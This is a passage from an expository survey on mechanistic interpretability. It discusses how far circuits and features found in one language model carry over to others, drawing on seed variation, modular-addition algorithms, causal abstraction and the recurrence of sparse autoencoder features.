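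The splits also appeared in the probabilities that the models assigned to the right answers, so they are not just a side effect of marking answers right or wrong. But the models' loss on their training text, the usual measure of how well training has gone, formed a single smooth cluster. A researcher who checked only that two runs had similar loss would have missed the difference.

Zhao and colleagues measured behaviour, not mechanisms. Two models that follow different rules must differ internally, but two that follow the same rule may too. The mechanisms therefore vary at least as much as the splits in behaviour.

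Runs also differ in less dramatic ways. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models of the same size and found similar average accuracy across nearly all seeds. But on individual questions, agreement between seeds was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting parameters.

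### Which population, and how large a sample

A claim's reference class is the set of model instances it is meant to cover. GPT-2 small belongs to many such sets, including models of its exact design, transformers trained mostly on English, and all language models. A mechanism may be universal in one set and rare in another, so "most models have this mechanism" has no definite meaning until the researcher names the class. Trott's study of attention heads deliberately uses a narrow class, Pythia models of four sizes trained from different random seeds.

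Broader classes are hard to sample. As Trott observes, companies and research groups release models for their own purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of the possible ones. The models are also not independent, because many learned from the same web pages, often from the Common Crawl archive, and some learned from text written by older models. *PhyloLM* (2024) notes that most new models are not built from scratch. Its method compares the tokens that models produce in the same contexts, much as geneticists compare variants of a gene across populations. It recovered known model families from these outputs alone. Shared ancestry can help a researcher extrapolate from one model to a close relative, but related models provide less evidence about a broader class than the same number of independent ones.

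The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share q of the class lacks M. The chance that n models drawn independently all have M is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If nine independent models all have M, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of the class that lacks M is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 28%. That is good evidence that most of the class has M, though about a quarter could still lack it. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 models that all have M. With a single model the bound is 95%, so one positive case is almost no evidence of how common M is.

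If the nine models are three base models and two fine-tuned versions of each, and fine-tuning never adds or removes M, there are only three independent cases. The bound then rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%, so the same nine positive results no longer show that even half the class has M. If fine-tuning sometimes adds or removes M, the bound lies between 63% and the value for nine independent models.

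Whether cases are independent also depends on the class of models the claim covers. Nine Pythia runs with different seeds are nine independent cases for a claim about Pythia models of that size. They are closer to one case for a claim about transformers trained on many kinds of data, because they share an architecture, training text and training recipe.

A single exception refutes a claim about all models, but not necessarily a claim about most models. If eight of nine independent models have M, the upper bound on the share without M is about 43%, so the data still support the claim that most models have M. All these figures hold only if researchers can tell without error whether each model has M, which is doubtful because extraction methods disagree.

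### Studying only the models that matter

Some researchers may reply that they don't need to sample from a population of models, because a few models have hundreds of millions of users and what matters is how those models work.

Trott accepts that if interpretability is idiographic, generalisation is not a concern. But he doubts that this describes the field, which has treated universal circuits as a goal. He also quotes Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if separately trained networks had little in common, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year." Models have kept changing, so a purely idiographic account of one can be out of date once its developer releases the next.

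This reply would be weaker if software could map any new model's circuits quickly, because nobody would need to infer them from an older model. Trott answers that researchers would still want to explain why some models share a circuit and others don't. That is a good scientific reason, but a developer who only wants to know whether its own model is safe wouldn't need that explanation.

The objection is therefore strongest for developers, who can experiment directly on the models they deploy. Outsiders who cannot see a closed model's parameters have to rely on evidence from other models. Even a developer's claim about one model generalises from the tested prompts to all the prompts that users will write. Similarly, Phan and colleagues point out that a claim about one person usually generalises from the occasions when researchers observed them to the rest of their life.

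### Families with many seeds

For researchers who want a population of models, Pythia is the most detailed public option. The original suite had one run at each of ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million, bringing those sizes to ten runs each, with 154 checkpoints per run. Two of the ten runs at 410 million were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss during training. A researcher who trained only one model of that size could easily have got an outlier.

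Repeated runs of the GPT-2 design are also available. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the small and medium sizes have five seeds each, though one medium run has a known fault. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses two further families, DataDecide and Delphi. Its DataDecide models include runs with different seeds on each of two text collections, so researchers can compare the effect of changing the seed with that of changing the data. Ten Llama-2-7B runs also exist, but van der Wal and colleagues note that they are not public.

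Small models are a poor guide to how much large ones vary between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far models with different seeds disagree about the next token. After an early period of agreement the models diverged, and only the larger ones later grew more alike again. This suggests that results from small models overstate the variation among large ones. But in Zhao and colleagues' question task, the split appeared in the six-layer models and not in the three-layer ones, so studying small models can also miss differences that emerge with size.

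Some mechanisms can't be studied in these families. Every Pythia model that van der Wal and colleagues tested scored no better than chance on several harder benchmarks, including Logiqa, a test of logical reasoning. If a model can't do a task, researchers can't learn how often a capable model would do it in a particular way by comparing ten seeds. The Pythia runs also stop after pretraining, so researchers can't use them to measure how much mechanisms vary after developers train models to follow instructions or refuse requests.

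## What it takes for two models to have the same mechanism

Researchers need a rule for what counts as the same mechanism before they can count how many models have one or check that a target model shares one with the source model. The rule depends on how much detail they compare.

Two programs that sort lists compute the same function, since they give the same output for every input, but they may use different algorithms. One might repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining item, while the other swaps neighbouring items until the list is in order. Two programs that both swap neighbouring items may run on different chips, so they use the same algorithm with different components.

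Language models can match in their components, their algorithm or their function. Matching components with matching connections guarantee the same algorithm, and the same algorithm guarantees the same function, but the reverse is not true in either case. In He and colleagues' study, retrained copies of GPT-2 small did almost equally well as the original at identifying indirect objects, yet changing their answers took fewer attention heads. The copies differed from the original at least in their components.

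*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the confusion about shared mechanisms to researchers who compare models without saying at which level. The levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the way it solves it and the physical parts that carry out the solution.

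### Why head numbers don't match

A researcher can't match components across two models by number. Each layer of GPT-2 small adds the outputs of its twelve heads, and the order of addition makes no difference. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in a layer, along with their parameters, therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Each layer has 479,001,600 equivalent orderings (12 × 11 × 10 and so on), and the random starting values help determine which one training produces. If two models of this design each have one name mover head in their tenth layer, the two heads will have the same number only one time in twelve. The neurons in a feed-forward block can also be reordered without changing the model's outputs, so their numbers don't identify matching neurons either.

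Layer numbers carry some information, because later layers use the output of earlier ones. But the ninth layer is three-quarters of the way through a twelve-layer model and near the start of an eighty-layer one, so researchers often compare layers by their relative depth.

### Five ways in which components can correspond

Trott borrows a solution from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells by properties such as gene expression, timing and connections. He proposes five axes along which components of two models might correspond.

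| Axis | What the two components have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | What they do, such as copying a name |
| Developmental | When they appear during training |
| Positional | Their layer, by number or by relative depth |
| Relational | Which other components they work with |
| Configurational | The region or shape they occupy in the space of possible parameters or activity |

According to Trott, only a match on the functional axis is necessary for saying that two components do the same thing. A match on the other axes makes the claim more convincing, and a mismatch can also be informative. Induction heads match on several axes. They occur in models of various sizes, form in a similar way during training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and by definition work with a previous token head.

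Evidence that two components both matter does not show that they have the same function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. For example, ablating a head that detects the repeated name could lower accuracy by the same amount as ablating a head that suppresses it. To identify a head's role, a researcher has to state what operation it performs and predict which later activity should change after an intervention and which should not.

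### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the token immediately before the current one. He scored every head by the average share of its attention that goes to the previous token:

score = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(3, 2), for example, is the attention the head gives to the second token when it processes the third. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

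He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran all 36 models on sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. At each checkpoint he recorded the score of each model's highest-scoring head.

These scores rose sharply around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in models of every size. Trott correlated the curves for each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

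The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, even if they rise at somewhat different times. The shared timing is more informative, though all the models learned from the same text with the same recipe. Trott also measured only attention and did not intervene on the heads, so the study does not show that they meet his own minimum standard, a shared function.

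### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can compare algorithms more directly in networks small enough to understand almost completely. A common task is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. For example, p is 12 on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers on a circle. It puts the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency:

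position of a = (cos wa, sin wa)

The network then combines the two positions to get the angle of the sum. This takes multiplication:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score:

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock with k = 1, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

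Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the clock algorithm and discovered a different one. Their pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead of multiplying their coordinates, which gives the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. For example, 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 both equal 1 on a clock. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre, and the midpoint of 7 and 6 is 0.97 from the centre on the other side, on the same line. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, regardless of the side. It can do this with an operation like taking an absolute value, which is easier for a feed-forward block than multiplication. The resulting score is approximately:

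pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm depends on how far apart a and b are. The right answer scores 0.97 for 7 + 6 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 7 + 1, the numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores 0. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases. Networks reduce the pizza algorithm's weakness by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

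Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with a constant-attention network, which always attended equally to both numbers. Both were trained with p = 59. When the team kept only one circle in each network, the constant-attention network got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores and the clock formula for 75%.

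The networks also differed when intact. The pizza algorithm averages the positions of a and b first, so nudging either one has the same effect on the scores, whereas in the clock algorithm the two effects usually differ. The similarity of the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

When the team trained networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention, more learned attention moved them from the pizza algorithm towards the clock algorithm. Other networks fitted neither, and only 34% of the single-layer transformers placed the numbers on near-perfect circles.

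Even the description of the pizza algorithm leaves out how the feed-forward block doubles the angle of the midpoint. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step by listing the block's outputs for every input. Two networks could therefore both use the pizza algorithm and still double the angle differently.

### The same family, different members

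Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by an operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group. A network trained on this group receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

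Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. This total is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock score.

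Most groups have several basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on the card-shuffling group with 50 different seeds. Most of the networks used two of the six non-trivial representations, typically the same two. Some used different ones or more than two, but none used the largest. They also trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each combination, and concluded that every network used the same general algorithm.

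Under weak universality, all the models learn solutions from one family, but which solution each model learns is partly arbitrary. Strong universality would mean that they all learn the same features and circuits. In modular addition, two networks can both use the clock algorithm with different frequencies. A researcher who knows the family knows what to look for in a target model, but still has to examine that model to find out which frequencies it uses.

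The claim of weak universality depends on describing the family correctly. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the card-shuffling experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts shuffles into cosets, which are sets such as "all the shuffles that put card 5 first". A neuron might become active only when the answer is not in that set. Enough such neurons can identify the answer by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

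Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. A neuron adds a contribution from each of the two shuffles, and the account predicts that these should cancel when the answer is in the neuron's coset. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they flipped the sign of both contributions, which preserves the cancellation, and fell to 0% when they flipped only one, which destroys it. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also proved that counting shared cosets would produce the pattern of scores that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for their algorithm.

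*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that both teams described individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise account of how the neurons combine. Its own account did not fit some of the 100 networks it examined. Chughtai and colleagues were right that networks trained from different seeds concentrate on a few representations, but researchers can find the same pattern in every model and still be wrong about the algorithm that produces it.

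### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, pizza and coset accounts all describe versions of one abstract algorithm. They name it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number must be 10.

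In their account, each frequency in a network supplies a clue of this kind. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to give exact remainders, so each clue is only approximate and favours a group of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Combining the clues leaves one answer.

The main evidence is that a single formula describes the input to most neurons in the first feed-forward layer of clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention:

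neuron's input = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fitted curves of this type in many networks without attention, and accuracy did not fall. Their theory also predicts that a network needs only a few frequencies, and that this number grows like the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in all three kinds of network, except that networks with one hidden layer and no learned positions for the numbers used every available frequency.

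McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ, and compare the clock and pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. They use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas Zhong's and Chughtai's teams used it for the computation at one frequency or representation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which level "algorithm" refers to.

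Whether two models have the same mechanism is also partly a factual question. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For every pair of inputs, they plotted the combined activity of all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. Both networks produced a filled disc. The pizza algorithm should produce this shape, because the midpoints lie at different distances from the centre, but the clock algorithm should produce a ring, because every pair with the same sum ends up at the same point on the circle.

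The team proved that neurons of the form above produce a disc if φ and ψ are always equal, and a four-dimensional doughnut if they are unrelated. They cannot produce the clock's ring. A network that received the two numbers' positions side by side, without adding them or passing them through attention, produced the doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

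This is good evidence that Zhong and colleagues overstated the internal difference between their networks. It does not cancel the differences they measured in the networks' outputs, and these matter for transport. Their constant-attention network used circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Suppose it is the source model:

- The finding that it combines several frequencies to isolate the answer should hold in most networks that fit the abstract algorithm.
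- The finding that it fails at certain values of a − b when only one circle remains would be false of their ordinary transformer, although both networks fit the abstract algorithm.
- The finding that removing frequency 17 damages it can hold only in a target that also uses frequency 17.

There is therefore no single answer to whether two networks have the same mechanism, only to whether they are similar enough for a particular transport claim. A more abstract description fits more models but predicts less about each one. Hu and colleagues likewise note that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change, as some studies have found across model sizes.

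### Testing for shared variables

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model with a variable for each intermediate result, then checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 1. In the algorithm, replacing S in the first sum with its value from the second gives 6 + 4 = 10. In the network, the researcher copies the activity that supposedly stands for S from the second run into the first. An output of 10 supports the algorithm, especially since neither original sum equals 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output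 matches the algorithm's.

The researcher must first decide which activity stands for S. An alignment assigns each variable a part of the network and a rule for translating that part's activity into the variable's value. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) emphasises that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a particular alignment.

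This makes the method useful for comparing models. S might be in one direction in layer 4 of the source and spread across several directions in layer 11 of the target. If each model has an alignment that passes the test, changing S has the same effect in both, whichever heads are involved. The test doesn't check steps that the proposed algorithm leaves out, so a network that computes S with the pizza algorithm and one that uses the clock algorithm could both pass. If the proposed algorithm has no intermediate variables, any two accurate networks pass.

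A more serious problem is that a flexible enough alignment can let almost any algorithm pass the test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network if the translation rule can be any function. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activity. A complicated enough rule can then recover the original inputs from the activity, compute S itself and write back activity that has the desired effect, so the rule performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

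The paper's experiments support this. On indirect object identification, alignments reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy even in untrained networks with random parameters. The alignments also worked on new examples, so the usual test on unseen data would not have exposed the problem.

Researchers can limit the translation rule to linear functions, which are too simple to do much computation. This is reasonable if the network represents the variable linearly. If it doesn't, a linear rule may miss it, and the researcher has to weigh the alignment's accuracy against its complexity. When comparing two models, it makes sense to allow the same kind of rule for both and to repeat the test on untrained copies. A high score in the target is evidence of a shared variable only if its untrained copy scores much lower.

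Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6*, part of an online set of standards for circuit research, requires similar safeguards. Researchers who say that a mechanism occurs in another model family must state their rule for matching components and the result they would expect by chance. One accepted rule is to match two heads if the directions in which they write have a similarity of at least 0.7. This comparison requires a common coordinate system, which separately trained models lack until someone constructs a map between them.

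### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

All these tests need a proposed algorithm, which researchers may not have for a complicated task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an algorithm without specifying that algorithm.

To test whether two models use the same algorithm for a task, researchers can make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each model's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to that of the other model. Here, similarity means that a linear transformation can turn one model's activity into the other's. The pair scores 0 if the models are more similar to their own variants every time, and 1 if neither similarity tends to be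 greater.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers, each with a different algorithm for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer that differed in architecture and parameters but kept its algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore measures degrees of similarity, and a researcher still has to decide whether two ways of sorting count as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva define sameness relative to a chosen level of detail because they argue that a definition that doesn't specify a level has absurd consequences.

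They then applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher could interpret Pythia-160M in place of the much larger Pythia-2.8B on this task.

The scores fit the earlier studies, but models within a family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their internal activity similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also required knowing the circuit of every model compared, including Pythia-2.8B, to choose which components to alter. It can therefore confirm that a small model is a good substitute for a large one only after someone has found the large model's circuit.

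## Whether separately trained models learn the same features

Finding a source model's mechanism in a target model would be much easier if models tended to learn the same things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) summarises as the claim that analogous features and circuits form in many different models.

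If separately trained models largely learn the same features, researchers might be able to draw up a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model instead of rediscovering the circuits every time. If they largely don't, Gurnee and colleagues argue, it makes less sense to spend months working out one model's circuits by hand, and researchers should put more effort into automated tools.

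### What different versions would license

Universality can be a claim about every model, about a family of solutions, or about how often something recurs.

Strong universality, in which every model learns the same features and circuits, would supply the correspondence premise outright.

Under weak universality, which Chughtai and colleagues proposed for modular addition and similar tasks, a researcher would know only which family of solutions to look for in the target model.

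A statistical version of the claim that separately trained models learn the same features specifies how many features recur and in what share of models. For example, if 5% of a model's neurons have counterparts in other models, a neuron picked at random from the source model has a 5% chance of having one in the target model. A researcher who knows which kinds of neurons recur can improve on those odds.

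### Neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. They considered this the smallest possible change, so the similarity they found should be a rough upper limit for models that differ in more ways.

They ran five models of each of two sizes on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they computed how strongly its activity correlated with that of every neuron in another model, and kept the highest correlation. The best of tens of thousands of correlations can be high by luck, so they needed a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons, which keeps nearly all the information in the layer but destroys the individual neurons, and searched again:

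excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

A neuron counted as universal if its best match exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the four other models. A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 would qualify if its baseline were 0.2, but not if it were 0.4.

About 1.3% of neurons qualified as universal in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had good matches in the other three, mostly at a similar depth. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, and most had a clear interpretation. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. A third makes the model less likely to produce a whole number between 1700 and 2050, the range in which most years in its training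 text would fall.

These results rule out strong universality for neurons, even among models trained almost identically. They are much weaker evidence about whether features are universal, because two networks can represent the same property with different combinations of neurons.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three-quarters, and over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

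They also ablated neurons by setting them to zero. Ablating all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means that about 6% of the neurons account for nearly all of the feed-forward blocks' effect on predictions, a result surprising enough to need replication. The experiment measured effects only within each model and did not test whether a neuron and its counterpart in another model have the same effect.

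### Matching features across models

Sparse autoencoders offer a way around the problem with neurons, because they look for directions instead. An autoencoder approximates the activity at one layer as a sum:

activity ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature direction the autoencoder learned, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current token. Most of the strengths are zero.

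Researchers can match features from two autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. This method works only if both autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model, since separately trained models have no common coordinates. To match features across models, researchers instead run both models on the same text and correlate how strongly the features activate.

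A score also needs a baseline, because a longer list of features offers more chances of a good match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows that, with image models, an untrained autoencoder's score for matching human-labelled concepts rose steadily as its list grew from 128 to 4,096 features. A comparison of two models needs both a lower baseline of this kind and an upper one, which is the method's score when it compares a model with itself.

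Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared two architectures and included upper baselines for the comparison. They used Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models had been trained on the same text collection and used the same tokenizer. The team trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features at every layer of both models, then looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature.

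| What Pythia's features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders for a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders for Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The team found almost no similarity when they compared neurons instead of features.

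Features with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple, such as features for a punctuation mark or a word prefix. These matches are the least informative, because both models read the same tokens and could both have a feature for commas even if they used commas in quite different ways. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The study also lacks a lower baseline for features. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidate matches in Mamba (24 × 24,576), and the team did not measure how high the best correlation would be if Mamba were untrained.

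Wang, Ge and colleagues then intervened on Mamba to find out how it continues repeated sequences. In a text of the form "A B … A", the model should predict B. In a transformer, a previous token head records A at B's position, where an induction head later finds it. Mamba follows much the same procedure, but at the layer that matters most, it combines A and B at the position after B. Replacing what entered the state at that position sharply lowered the score for B, while replacing it at other positions had little effect. The abstract algorithm therefore carries over from transformers to Mamba, but a researcher who intervened on the state at B's position, as the transformer's circuit would suggest, would miss the step that combines A and B.

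Some features also match across much larger models. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared Google's Gemini Embedding 2 with an eight-billion-parameter model from the Nemotron family. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Each model had a list of 131,072 features. About 11,000 pairs, only 8% of the list, had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The matches included features for trade tariffs and for trigonometric half-angle identities, which are harder to dismiss than features for commas.

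### How much of the difference comes from the autoencoder

A low match rate between models may be due more to differences between the autoencoders than between the models. The average correlation was 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba, but Wang, Ge and colleagues found only 0.81 when they compared two autoencoders trained on Pythia. The correlation fell short of a perfect 1 by 0.26 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. By this rough estimate, nearly three-quarters of the apparent difference between the two models comes from training the autoencoder twice.

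Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity of Llama 3 8B, differing only in random seed, shared only about 30% of their features, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026).

Later studies show that the figure depends heavily on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Lim and colleagues varied how many features could be active on each token, and Peng and colleagues varied the length of the list. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared types of autoencoder, including one that keeps a fixed number of active features and one that only penalises activity. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each autoencoder with one trained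 on 500 million tokens.

| Study | Model | Autoencoder setting | Share of features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512, 4,096 or 32,768 features | 91.8%, 87.0%, 54.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 64, 128 or 256 active per token | 64%, 56%, 3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Fixed number active, or penalty | 52%, 81% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 5, 25 or 50 million training tokens | 2.2%, 16.9%, 28.9% |

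The studies define recurrence differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Within each row, the language model stays exactly the same.

As the autoencoders' feature lists got longer, the share of matching features fell from 91.8% to 54.5%, but their number rose from 470 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory of atomic features. They assume that every vector in a model is a sum of a few features from one fixed list, and they prove that, under certain conditions, this list is the only efficient way to describe the vectors. An autoencoder too small to hold the whole list should recover the most common features first, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones.

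Consistent with this, the team found that 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature list from the Gemini model had matches in all five longer lists, and that common features were more likely to persist. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gave lists that shared at most 15%. But length alone does not explain the fall to 54.5%, because the team also doubled the number of active features from 32 to 64 at the last step. Lim and colleagues' results show that this setting can matter a great deal, although they got 3% partly because about four-fifths of the features were almost never active.

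Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason why features fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable features of different runs lay in much the same subspace but pointed in different directions within it. Similarly, two people can both correctly locate points on a map when one measures distances north and east and the other measures northeast and southeast.

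To check that this could happen in an autoencoder, the team made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Separate runs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The unstable features in GPT-2 were also spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so finding the same subspace again narrows down their location only a little.

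Unstable features seem to affect the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from an autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's activity, then ran the rest of the model on the result. Removing stable features damaged the predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random parameters, most of the stable features disappeared, so recurrence depends on something the model has learned. Automatically written descriptions were a worse guide to whether a feature reflected learning, because features from the random model could still score well on them.

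Good performance does not guarantee the same features either. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 25 million tokens reproduced Gemma's activity almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but shared few features with it. They also tried a looser rule, which required only that two separate matching procedures gave a feature the same partner. After 5 million tokens, 66.6% of features passed this rule and 2.2% passed the strict one. Some pairs that passed the looser rule had little in common. In one pair, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

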